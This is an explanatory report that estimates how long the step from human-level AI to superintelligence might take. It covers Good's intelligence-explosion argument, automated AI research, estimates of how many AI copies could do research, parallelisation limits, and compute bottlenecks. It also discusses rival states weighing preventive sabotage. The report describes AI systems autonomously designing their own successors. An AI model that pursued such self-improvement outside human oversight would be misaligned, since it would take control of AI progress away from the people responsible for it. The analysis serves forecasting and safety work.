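# From human-level AI to superintelligence: estimating how long it would take, and what rivals would do about it

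## What the interval is and why it might be short

Human-level AI (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as a capable human. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far better than the best humans, or than large human organisations, at nearly all cognitive work. The interval is the calendar time between a stated human-level milestone and a stated superintelligence milestone. It could last decades, but it might last only months, because AI research is cognitive work and a company with human-level AI could run a very large number of copies of it to improve AI.

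The length of the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence determines how useful a date for human-level AI is to forecasters. If the interval is a few months, the two milestones are nearly one event, and a law or safety method that isn't ready for superintelligence when human-level AI arrives will probably not be ready in time. If the interval is twenty years, even a good forecast of human-level AI leaves most of what happens afterward uncertain.

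The length of the interval determines how much a state loses by being behind. Suppose a state trails the leader by one year. If the interval is six months, the leader reaches superintelligence while the trailing state is still six months short of human-level AI. If the interval is ten years, the trailing state has human-level AI for nine years before the leader reaches superintelligence, and can use that time to catch up or bargain. A trailing government that expects a short interval therefore has some reason for preventive action, meaning force or sabotage now to stop a rival from becoming much stronger later. One proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would use the threat of sabotage as a deterrent.

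### Good's argument

The case for a short interval goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. Good's better-known version dates from 1965. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, later filled in its premises. In steps, it runs:

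1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on down the line.
5. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

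Step 5 does not follow, because a machine that can design better machines need not do so ever faster or by ever larger amounts. The argument also needs what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This thesis could fail through diminishing returns. In Chalmers's example, a 10% gain in one generation yields only a 5% gain in the next and 2.5% in the one after. Every machine in that series designs a better one, as step 4 requires, but the combined gains never take the series more than about 21% above its starting point.

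How long the growth takes is a separate question from how large it is. Chalmers quotes a 1996 argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, in which computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' working time. Once the researchers are AIs running on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings fit within four years. The argument depends on every doubling taking the same amount of work. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, the researchers' extra speed only offsets the extra work, and every doubling takes two calendar years. If each takes three times as much work, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the researchers keep getting faster.

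So the argument depends on whether research capacity grows faster than the remaining problems get harder. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, find the same gap in Good's reasoning, because an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if a shortage of some input slows the self-improvement loop. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that ideas nearly always become harder to find. Thorstad's main example is Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and the doublings continued only because the industry kept adding labour and capital.

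That is good evidence that difficulty rises. It is weaker evidence that difficulty will rise faster than research effort grows, because better chips did not directly supply the industry with more chip designers, whereas a better AI model could supply an AI company with more and better researchers. Thorstad is also arguing against a very strong claim, that growth will keep accelerating until machines exceed humans by as much as humans exceed mice. A short interval requires less than that. Chalmers points out that the proportionality thesis has to hold only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence, and a steady gain of 10% per generation compounds to a hundredfold gain in 49 generations. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to the sceptics co-written by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, likewise separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong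 one, and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying.

### How a company builds and runs a frontier model

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), describes how AI companies currently make a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its day. In the first stage, pretraining, the company has a large neural network predict text from an enormous stock of human writing and adjusts the network's parameters (its internal numerical settings) to reduce the errors. The company then fine-tunes the model in several rounds. Much of this fine-tuning is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process reinforces whatever succeeded. All of this uses training compute, the computing power that goes into making a model.

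Once a model is trained, its parameters stay fixed, and the company can load them onto as many chips as it can spare. Each running copy uses inference compute, and uses more when the model reasons at length before answering. A human expert takes decades to train and works at one speed, while a company can start a thousand identical copies of a trained model, run them faster on better hardware, and stop them when the work is done.

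Deciding what should go into the next model takes research, and most of that research is experiments. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, describes a typical month at an AI company. One big training run takes up most of the chips. Several teams share the rest, and each does about one small training run a week, with even smaller runs in between to find bugs. Ideas that work at small scale get a larger test, and the best of them go into the big run. The computing power used for these tests is called experiment compute.

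People do the remaining work, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) divides into engineering (writing code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). An automated researcher is one running copy of an AI that can do the job of a human AI researcher. Research effort is the combined input to AI research from people, automated researchers and experiments.

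Much of what research effort produces is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. If a new method halves the compute needed, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, algorithmic progress cut the training compute needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) at text prediction by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 times a year.

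Higher algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips train a more capable model. Copies of that model do more or better research, which raises algorithmic efficiency again. Kokotajlo and Lifland concentrate on software because this loop can run without new chip factories. A company can use a better algorithm almost at once, while a better chip design takes a long time to reach production at scale. The speed-up is the pace of AI progress divided by its pace before AI did much of the research. A speed-up of 5 means that a year's progress at the old pace takes about ten weeks.

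### Where the interval starts and stops

An estimate of the interval means little unless its start and end points are specified, and the main sources choose different ones. *AI 2027* has four milestones, three of which concern only skill at AI research. Forethought starts from an AI that could replace every researcher at an AI company. Google DeepMind's report compares AI with people in general and sets a much higher bar for superintelligence than for AGI.

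| Milestone | Source | What the AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Kokotajlo and Lifland | Do the coding in AI research at 30 times the speed of the company's best coder, with 30 copies for every human researcher, on 5% of the company's compute |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo and Lifland | Do the whole job of the best human AI researcher, with the same advantages in speed and numbers |
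| Superintelligent AI researcher | Kokotajlo and Lifland | Exceed the best AI researcher by twice the gap between the company's median researcher and its best |
| Superintelligence | Kokotajlo and Lifland | Exceed the best professional at every cognitive task by twice the gap between the field's median professional and its best |
| Full replacement of researchers | Forethought | Take over the work of every researcher at an AI company |
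| AGI | Genewein and colleagues | Match the median human at most cognitive tasks |
| ASI | Genewein and colleagues | Outperform large, well-coordinated groups of human experts at virtually all tasks |

*AI 2027* places a superintelligent AI researcher twice as far above the best human researcher as the best is above the median, measured on a logarithmic scale. If the best human researcher is four times as good as the median one, the superintelligent AI researcher is sixteen times as good as the best.

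These milestones require different abilities. A superhuman coder may be poor at choosing which experiment to run, and by definition it needs no abilities outside AI research. DeepMind's AGI has broad abilities, but it only has to match the median human, who cannot do AI research, so it might be unable to replace a company's researchers. But Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, as current models already are. An AI that can replace a company's researchers might come before or after either of the other two.

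The length of the interval depends heavily on the starting point. *Takeoff Forecast* (April 2025, replaced by the same team's new model that December) gives median dates that put superintelligence thirteen months after the superhuman coder but only five months after the superintelligent AI researcher. Estimates of "a year" and "five months" could therefore come from the same forecast.

The choice of end point matters even more, and the definitions differ in kind. *AI 2027* requires an AI that is better than the best professional at each task. DeepMind's report compares the AI with a group of people, and allows a single ASI to consist of millions of instances working in parallel. To illustrate this standard, Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem using 2010 technology. An ASI would reliably outperform them, and in perhaps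 a tenth of the time.

Many human-level copies might meet that standard together even if no single copy were cleverer than a person. In ten years, 30,000 experts put in 300,000 working years. Ten thousand copies of an expert-level AI, each working at 30 times human speed, would put in as many in one calendar year. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level instances, each running orders of magnitude faster than it could at first. They find it hard to argue that this would not amount to the step from AGI to ASI.

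The arithmetic counts only labour. Some problems cannot be split into thousands of parts for workers to tackle in parallel, and some depend on experiments that nobody can speed up. Large human organisations also benefit greatly from having specialists who know different things. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether copies of one model, given different instructions and material, would benefit in the same way. The starting level also matters. A million people of median ability could not replace a physics department, and a million copies at that level might not be able to either. The argument is strong for copies that match experts across most fields. On DeepMind's definition, the interval could then be little more than the time it takes to find enough chips and organise the copies, while on the definition in *AI 2027*, most of the progress would still be to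 come. In either case, a rival state would have reason to fear the copies' combined output.

### The route through automated research

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI. One is scaling up compute, models and data. Another is a paradigm shift, such as a new architecture or training method that replaces today's. Superintelligence might also emerge from large collectives of AGI agents, or from recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The routes can run in parallel and reinforce one another.

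The following sections estimate the interval for the recursive route, through automated research, because Good's argument applies to that route and the interval could become very short there. The other routes also bear on the estimate, since extra chips allow more copies to run, the copies have to work as a collective, and one of them may find the new paradigm.

This route is usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI, but the term causes confusion because people define it differently. A 2026 note by METR, a research organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, compares the definitions. All of them involve AI capabilities feeding back into improving AI. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply the term to any such feedback. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic's *When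 AI builds itself* has the strictest definition, which requires an AI that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy.

Two people can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether RSI has begun. In the loosest sense, it began years ago. Genewein and colleagues count automated searches for better network designs and AI-assisted chip design as weak forms of it. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that "We are not there yet" in the strictest sense.

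Recursive self-improvement (RSI) can run through a whole research organisation of people, AI agents, automated tests and data centres. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out, it does not require a single program that rewrites its own code. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways the loop might run: AI can write better code and designs for the next system, it can produce data and tools that later systems learn from, and groups of AIs can divide up work and reinvest what they save. For the process to be recursive, the ability to improve must itself keep improving. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a scale by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that is based on this criterion. In weak RSI, a system improves within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns, while in strong RSI the method improves too. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*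 (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, draws a similar line between bounded self-refinement and open-ended self-improvement, and criticises labels such as "self-play" and "self-reward" for hiding it.

A forecaster cannot tell from any of these meanings whether the interval is short. A company could hand all its research to AI and still see progress slow as the problems got harder. Progress could also accelerate without full automation, if people kept a small part of the work and that part did not hold up the rest. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore says the loop starts to amplify itself when a gain in AI's research ability adds more to future research than the growing difficulty takes away, not when AI reaches a particular level of intelligence.

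Cunningham and colleagues drop recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a technical term and replace it with "self-sustaining acceleration", which is more useful for an estimate. It means progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as people or chips. They keep "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical extreme in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time, which is physically impossible. Most writers use that term more loosely, to mean a self-sustaining acceleration strong enough to compress years of AI progress into months or less, and this looser sense is the one that matters for the interval.

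### The order of the estimate

Estimating the initial speed-up, on the day the automated researchers start work, takes two steps. The first is to work out how many of them a company can run with its inference compute, and how much faster they would make research. Researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's work, so a thousand times as many will not make research go a thousand times as fast. The second step is to account for experiments, since the new researchers have to share the existing supply of experiment compute.

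The next step is to test whether each improvement in AI adds enough research effort to produce the next, harder one. This determines whether the initial speed-up grows or fades. Once we know that and have specified two milestones, we can calculate the time between them. We work through these steps using an invented company and round, illustrative numbers. Real companies have already handed part of their research to AI, so we can then compare the result with measurements of how much faster they have become.

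The report then considers the rivals' point of view. Chalmers's version of Good's argument holds only if there are no "defeaters", such as active prevention. If a rival state believed the estimate, it might decide to try to stop the leader from reaching superintelligence. Whether it would have good reason to do so depends on what it stands to lose by waiting, what sabotage could achieve, and what the leader could offer it instead.

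## Counting the automated researchers and what they add up to

We can estimate how many automated researchers a company could run by dividing the total output of the chips set aside for them by the output each researcher needs. Companies measure this output in tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model reads and writes.

copies = (chips set aside × tokens per second per chip) ÷ tokens per second per researcher

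The invented company has 1,000 human researchers and uses 200,000 chips to run AI models for research. Each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second, for a total of 200 million tokens a second. If a copy thinking at human speed uses 10 tokens a second, the company can run 20 million copies.

That count assumes that an AI needs as much thinking as a person to do the same work. It may need more, because it writes out steps that a person would skip, rereads the same files and abandons many attempts. If it needs 100 times as many tokens, each copy uses the whole output of one chip, and the count falls to 200,000. That is still 200 copies for every human researcher. Most of the calculations below use this lower count.

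### The chips and their output

Estimators often overstate the number of chips by counting a company's whole fleet as research inference, although training runs, experiments and paying customers also use those chips. If the invented company's 200,000 chips were a tenth of its fleet, counting the whole fleet would give 2 million copies. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) says that demand for models is growing faster than capacity. A company that moves chips from customers to research gives up revenue, which it may need to pay for the chips. It might accept the loss if it expected the research to be worth more, but an estimator who assumes this should say so.

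Output per chip rises as software improves. OpenAI reports that its model GPT‑5.6 Sol rewrote much of the low-level code that runs on the chips, and that this and related work cut the cost of serving models by 20%, which allows 25% more output at the same cost. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, estimates that the efficiency of running language models doubles about every six months. At that rate, the same chips could run four times as many copies of a model after a year, as long as the company used none of the gain to run a larger model.

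The chips that train a model can run a great many copies of it, because training processes an enormous amount of text in a short time. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as predicting it, because the chips also have to work out how to adjust the parameters. Writing a token takes roughly as much computation as predicting one, so in the time the chips take to train on one token, they could in principle write about three.

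Suppose a company trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days. In the next 100 days, the same chips could generate about 90 trillion tokens. That is about 10 million a second, enough to run a million copies at 10 tokens a second each. The model's size doesn't change this result, since a larger model takes proportionately more compute both to train and to run.

Generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does, because a chip can process a long passage of existing text at once but must produce new tokens one at a time. If that made the chips a tenth as productive, the estimate would fall from a million copies to 100,000. Reinforcement learning raises the estimate, because a company needs extra chips for it and can also use them to run copies.

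### Two estimates from 2024 and 2025

In an early and influential count, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) estimated that there could be perhaps 100 million human-equivalent automated researchers, working day and night. Aschenbrenner expected companies to have tens of millions of AI chips by 2027 and assumed that people think at about 100 tokens a minute, a rough guess based on the speed of an internal monologue.

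Those figures imply a total output of about 170 million tokens a second, close to the invented company's 200 million. Aschenbrenner's count is five times the example's 20 million almost entirely because he uses a rate of 100 tokens a minute, about a sixth of the example's 10 a second. He also doesn't allow for an AI needing many more tokens than a person for the same work. The example assumes it needs 100 times as many, which would lower his count by a factor of 100.

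Aschenbrenner considered the exact numbers unimportant as long as they were plausible. He concluded that a million times as much research effort would make algorithmic progress perhaps only ten times as fast, which would still fit a decade's progress into a year. A hundredfold error in the count matters less if most of the extra researchers add little.

Eth and Davidson don't need an exact count either. They argue that soon after AI can do all of a company's research, it will be possible to run "orders of magnitude more" automated researchers than there are leading human ones. This claim is safer than Aschenbrenner's, and the example's lower count of 200 copies per human researcher would satisfy it. But it is too vague to estimate a speed-up from, because it could mean a hundred times as many researchers or a million times as many.

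### How much inference researchers use now

AI companies have begun to move computing power from other research uses to AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported that the share of research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not publish the share, but the share must have started at 1% or less, because it cannot now exceed 100%. Internal use of agent tokens grew about 22-fold over the same period. OpenAI cautions that neither number measures research progress.

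Other figures show similarly fast growth. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the median member of its research staff used 56 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Emberson's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, values the researchers' use at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. Monthly doubling cannot last long on a fixed stock of chips, because a use that starts at 1% of their capacity would take up all of it in under seven months.

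OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), an account of a later OpenAI report, gives 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day in the autumn.

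These ratios are far below the invented company's 200 copies per researcher, partly because today's agents need people to direct them. OpenAI found that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People's attention therefore limits how many agents are useful, even if the chips could run more. An automated researcher, as defined here, would not need that supervision, so a company could go fairly quickly from a few agents per person to as many as its chips could run.

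OpenAI's spending also gives a rough check on the number of tokens an AI needs. GPT‑5.6 Sol costs outside developers $30 per million output tokens, so a copy writing 10 tokens a second would cost about $8.60 for an eight-hour day. In mid-August the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of inference a day. Dividing by 3.1 agent workdays gives about $190 per workday, some twenty times the $8.60. Dividing a median by an average probably understates the ratio, because the heaviest tenth of users each spent over $7,000 a day. Much of the money, however, pays for reading text rather than writing it. Even so, the comparison suggests that a factor of 100 is not too high, and that an estimate based on the speed of human thought alone would give far too many copies.

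It is also a mistake to measure insight by counting tokens, because an agent can run for eight hours and produce nothing useful. In the later OpenAI figures that The Rundown AI reports, agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said the ideas they discussed for one recent model, GPT‑6 Astra, came from people, but that agents had helped find key ideas for the next, GPT‑6.2 Astra.

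*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about what might hold back automated research. Two of them expected no shortage of ideas, since AI can already generate plenty, but thought it would be hard to tell good ideas from bad. A company that doubles its token output can double its list of ideas without getting any better at choosing among them. The formula for the number of copies therefore gives a number of assistants, not researchers, unless the AI can do the whole job, including choosing which ideas to pursue.

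### From copies to research speed

The parallel exponent, λ, expresses how much faster research goes when more researchers work on it at once:

research pace = speed of each copy × (copies ÷ human researchers)^λ

The pace before automation is 1, and a copy's speed is 1 if it works as fast as a person. Doubling the number of researchers would double the pace if λ were 1, but at λ = 0.5 it takes four times as many researchers to double the pace. The invented company's 200,000 copies at human speed increase its number of researchers about 200-fold, so research goes about 14 times as fast, roughly the square root of 200.

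Duplicated work is one reason λ is below 1. Trammell (2026) compares research with manufacturing in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A second, identical factory doubles the output of goods, but a second research team adds almost nothing unless its work differs from the first team's.

Coordinating researchers takes effort. Trammell notes that a million of them would need plans that do not overlap, a way to learn from one another's results, and a way to combine their work. Automated researchers have advantages here because they can all start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment records without years of training. Aschenbrenner adds that a company would only have to teach one copy about its systems before replicating it.

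The same uniformity also means that copies are not independent minds. If a reviewer misses one flaw in ten, three reviewers with independent errors would all miss a given flaw one time in a thousand, but three copies that always make the same errors would all miss it one time in ten. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

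Identical copies are still useful when a company can give them different tasks. A thousand duplicates of a good engineer could fix a thousand separate bugs. They would help much less with a problem that needed an approach this engineer would never think of. Trammell expects that companies could eventually fine-tune copies to differ more in how they think than people do, though at present copies are much less diverse than a human team of the same size.

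Genewein and colleagues discuss a related limit, which they call the abstraction barrier. An AI that learned mostly from human writing might be unable to get beyond the concepts in it, so no single copy would exceed human level. Many copies could still reach superintelligence collectively, but only if they complemented one another and λ stayed high enough for large numbers to matter.

The λ of 0.5 is illustrative, and evidence for a better value is hard to find. Aschenbrenner's tenfold speed-up from a millionfold increase in effort would imply a λ of about 0.17 if the difficulty of working in parallel caused the entire shortfall. But he regards limited experiment compute, the subject of the next section, as the most important bottleneck.

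Aschenbrenner also relays his friend James Bradbury's objection that if extra researchers speed up progress so much, the tens of thousands of academics in machine learning should contribute more than they do to progress at the leading companies. A low λ would explain why they contribute so little. But academics also have far fewer chips than the companies and cannot see their code, so their small contribution is weak evidence of how much extra researchers inside a company would add.

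### More copies or faster ones

A company can also use its chips to run fewer copies at a higher speed. In the invented company, 10,000 copies at 20 times human speed use as many tokens as 200,000 at human speed. With λ = 0.5, having ten times as many researchers speeds up research by a factor of about 3.2, and multiplying by 20 for their speed gives about 63 times the earlier pace. Faster copies do better because one researcher working 20 times as fast doesn't duplicate anyone's work and can build each step on the last.

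The size of the advantage depends on λ:

| λ | 200,000 copies at human speed | 10,000 copies at 20 times human speed | 20 million copies at human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 63 | 141 |
| 0.8 | 69 | 126 | about 2,800 |
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 20,000 |

At λ = 0.3, the 10,000 fast copies outperform even the 20 million slow ones. At λ = 1, only total output matters. The table also shows that errors in the count matter less when λ is lower. If the AI needs 100 times as many tokens as the estimator assumed, the pace falls by a factor of 100 at λ = 1, by 10 at λ = 0.5, and by only 4 at λ = 0.3.

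Running copies faster usually reduces their total output, because companies keep chips busy by serving many requests at once, and speeding up each request means serving fewer together. If running the copies at 20 times human speed halved the total output, the company could run only 5,000 of them. The pace would then be about 45, still three times that of the slower copies. Aschenbrenner, who also expected some loss from running copies faster, thought a company might run a million at 100 times human speed.

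The lower count assumes each copy needs 1,000 tokens a second to keep up with a person, so a copy running at 20 times human speed would need 20,000. No model can produce tokens that fast if each depends on the one before. Running copies at that speed is therefore realistic only if the model can process most of the tokens in parallel, as it can when reading a long file or trying several approaches at once.

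OpenAI already sells a limited form of this in the highest setting of GPT‑5.6, which has four agents work on a task in parallel. This uses more tokens but finishes demanding tasks sooner. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of complex command-line work, the score rose from 88.8% to 91.9%. Parallel work can therefore improve speed and quality somewhat on tasks of this size, but this result isn't enough to estimate λ for research projects that last months and involve thousands of agents.

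### Waiting for training runs

The figure of 63 assumes everything a researcher does can go 20 times as fast. Thinking and coding might, but thinking faster doesn't make an experiment finish sooner. Trammell calls this the serial depth of experiments. Each step of a training run starts from the result of the one before, so extra chips allow more runs at once without shortening the chain of steps in each. Faster chips or better methods can shorten it.

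Suppose a tenth of the time between an idea and its result is waiting that no one can speed up. A copy that does everything else 20 times as fast as a person finishes only about 7 times as fast overall, and the invented company's pace drops from 63 to about 22. If half the time is waiting, the copy is less than twice as fast as a person overall, and the pace is only 6. The company would do better with 200,000 copies at human speed, which reach a pace of 14 by running many projects at once. The two options give the same pace when waiting takes up about 18% of the time.

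The longest wait is for a new model. Eth and Davidson list training time, which could be months for each generation, as one of two major obstacles to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. At 14 times the old pace, the invented company's automated researchers would do a year's worth of research in 26 days and nearly five years' worth during a four-month training run. Most of the resulting improvements could not make the researchers themselves more capable until a later run.

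Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms also make training more efficient, so successive runs could get shorter. That is possible, but the company has to use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the run, which leaves less for improving the model. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, the company can train a better model in the same four months or an equally good one in two. To halve the training time and still give the new model the benefit of twice as much compute as the last, it needs a fourfold gain. With a fourfold gain in every generation, the runs could take four months, then two, then one.

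A company can improve an existing model without a long training run by fine-tuning it, giving it better tools or finding a cheaper way to run it. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which single innovations of this kind often improved performance in particular domains as much as using more than five times the training compute, and occasionally as much as using about 100 times. Aschenbrenner expects the automated researchers to begin with gains of this sort. Training time therefore limits progress less in the first few months, when such gains are plentiful, than it would later if further progress required a new model.

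### Trammell's ceiling

The formula for research pace has no upper limit. It implies that at any λ above zero, enough researchers could achieve any pace, which is impossible. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to identify improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* similarly warns that the standard economic model is likely to mislead forecasters who apply it far beyond the conditions in which anyone has observed research.

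Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort can be used at any moment, and any effort above it is wasted. The ceiling depends on the tools and methods available for dividing up research and combining the results, which Trammell calls parallelization technology. He gives Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents as an example. If the invented company's tools could use only 50,000 copies at human speed, its pace at λ = 0.5 would be about 7, whether it ran 200,000 copies or 20 million.

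Progress after full automation depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as research effort, it has no effect and the usual models hold. If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology as a whole improves, an explosion still occurs, but later. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

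Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to an explosion, but argues that past data alone cannot show that it will, and especially not when. Human research fields have rarely had more researchers than they could use, so their history offers little evidence of how many they could use.

The ceiling limits how many researchers a company can use at once, but each researcher could still become more capable, as Trammell acknowledges. Coordination might also get much easier. Aschenbrenner suggests that automated researchers could share their internal states directly instead of writing messages to one another. If that worked, the main remaining limit would be the time experiments take. Automated researchers could also work on raising the ceiling, although Trammell points out that this is itself research and subject to the same limits.

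The ceiling also matters less to whether the interval is short than to whether there is an explosion in the strict sense, in which progress keeps accelerating. Even without continued acceleration, a company whose rate of progress had risen tenfold would make a decade's progress in a year, which could be enough to reach superintelligence, depending on how far away it was. The ceiling would rule out a large initial speed-up only if it were low, close to the number of researchers a company already employs.

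Nobody knows how low the ceiling is, and Trammell says the question has barely been studied. One test would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and compare how far they get in a fixed time. The problem could be making NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, train more efficiently. The point at which extra agents stopped helping would be a first estimate of the ceiling for that problem. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly researchers can raise it.

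## Allowing for the computing power that research needs

With 10,000 copies working at 20 times human speed, the invented company has about 63 times as much research labour as before, after allowing for duplicated work. But its supply of chips for experiments hasn't grown. Researchers can rarely predict from theory whether a change to a neural network will help, so they test it by training one model with the change and one without it. The automated researchers can propose far more changes than people could, but they have to test them on the same chips.

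### Where the research chips go

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. The estimate starts from documents that OpenAI showed investors, which listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, the latter being one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, which makes research $2 billion, and estimated the cost of each released model separately.

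Two Chinese companies later had to disclose similar figures when they went public. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final runs at 22.6% of this spending for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, compared with 9.6% for OpenAI. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often when jobs fail and researchers stop to debug them.

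This spending shows that companies find experiments valuable, but not whether more or better researchers could manage with fewer experiments. We would need to know this to estimate the speed-up.

### How easily labour can replace compute

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per worker. At σ = 0, research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, as a taxi firm needs a car for every driver, and extra drivers without cars add nothing. When σ is high, a company can largely make up for a shortage of compute with more labour. A shortage of one input caps research output, however plentiful the other is, only when σ is below 1.

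Economists usually combine the inputs with a constant-elasticity production function:

research effort = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is experiment compute and L is research labour, both measured relative to their levels before automation. The weight on compute, γ, is roughly compute's initial share of research spending. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, so K^γ × L^(1−γ) replaces it there.

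In the invented company, K stays at 1, L rises to 63, and the weights are equal. At σ = 0.5 both of the inner exponents are −1, and research effort is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/63), or 1.97. If the company added infinitely many copies, the second term would vanish and effort would reach 2. The other columns show how the result depends on the assumptions:

| σ | Effort with equal weights | Ceiling with unlimited labour, equal weights | Effort with two-thirds weight on compute |
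|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 4.7 | 16 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 7.9 | none | 4.0 |
| 2 | 20 | none | 11 |

A weight of two-thirds is probably more realistic for a leading company. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used it in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guessing that compute accounts for between 59% and 75% of research spending. This weight cuts the result by about half at both σ = 1 and σ = 2.

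The ceiling also rises quickly as σ approaches 1. At σ = 0.8 it is eight times as high as at σ = 0.5. So even if labour and compute are "complements", meaning that σ is below 1, the speed-up is not necessarily small.

The company could also move chips from running copies to running experiments. Suppose it uses 200,000 chips for each. At σ = 0.5, moving half of the chips that run copies to experiments would leave 5,000 copies and raise research effort from 2.0 to 2.9, because labour was so plentiful that losing some hardly mattered. Models of the feedback loop often omit this choice. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, leaves the allocation of compute among uses to future research.

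### One set of data, two opposite answers

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the main attempt to measure σ for AI research. It uses 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI (2016–2024), DeepMind (2014–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). For each observation, Whitfill and Wu estimated headcount, average wages, the rental price of compute, and the compute used for training and research. They then looked at how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

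Their baseline version treats raw compute as the input, as the example above does, and gives σ = 2.58. With that value, the invented company's research effort would rise 23-fold.

Whitfill and Wu's alternative version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. If a method has to be tested at nearly full scale, each test needs more compute as the models grow. This version gives σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

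The versions give different results because they price the same purchases differently. One uses the price of a unit of computation, which fell steeply relative to wages. Companies bought so much more computation that it took a growing share of their spending, as happens when a cheaper input can replace a more expensive one. The other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because training runs grew faster than computation got cheaper. By that measure, companies spent a growing share of their money on the input that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't replace it.

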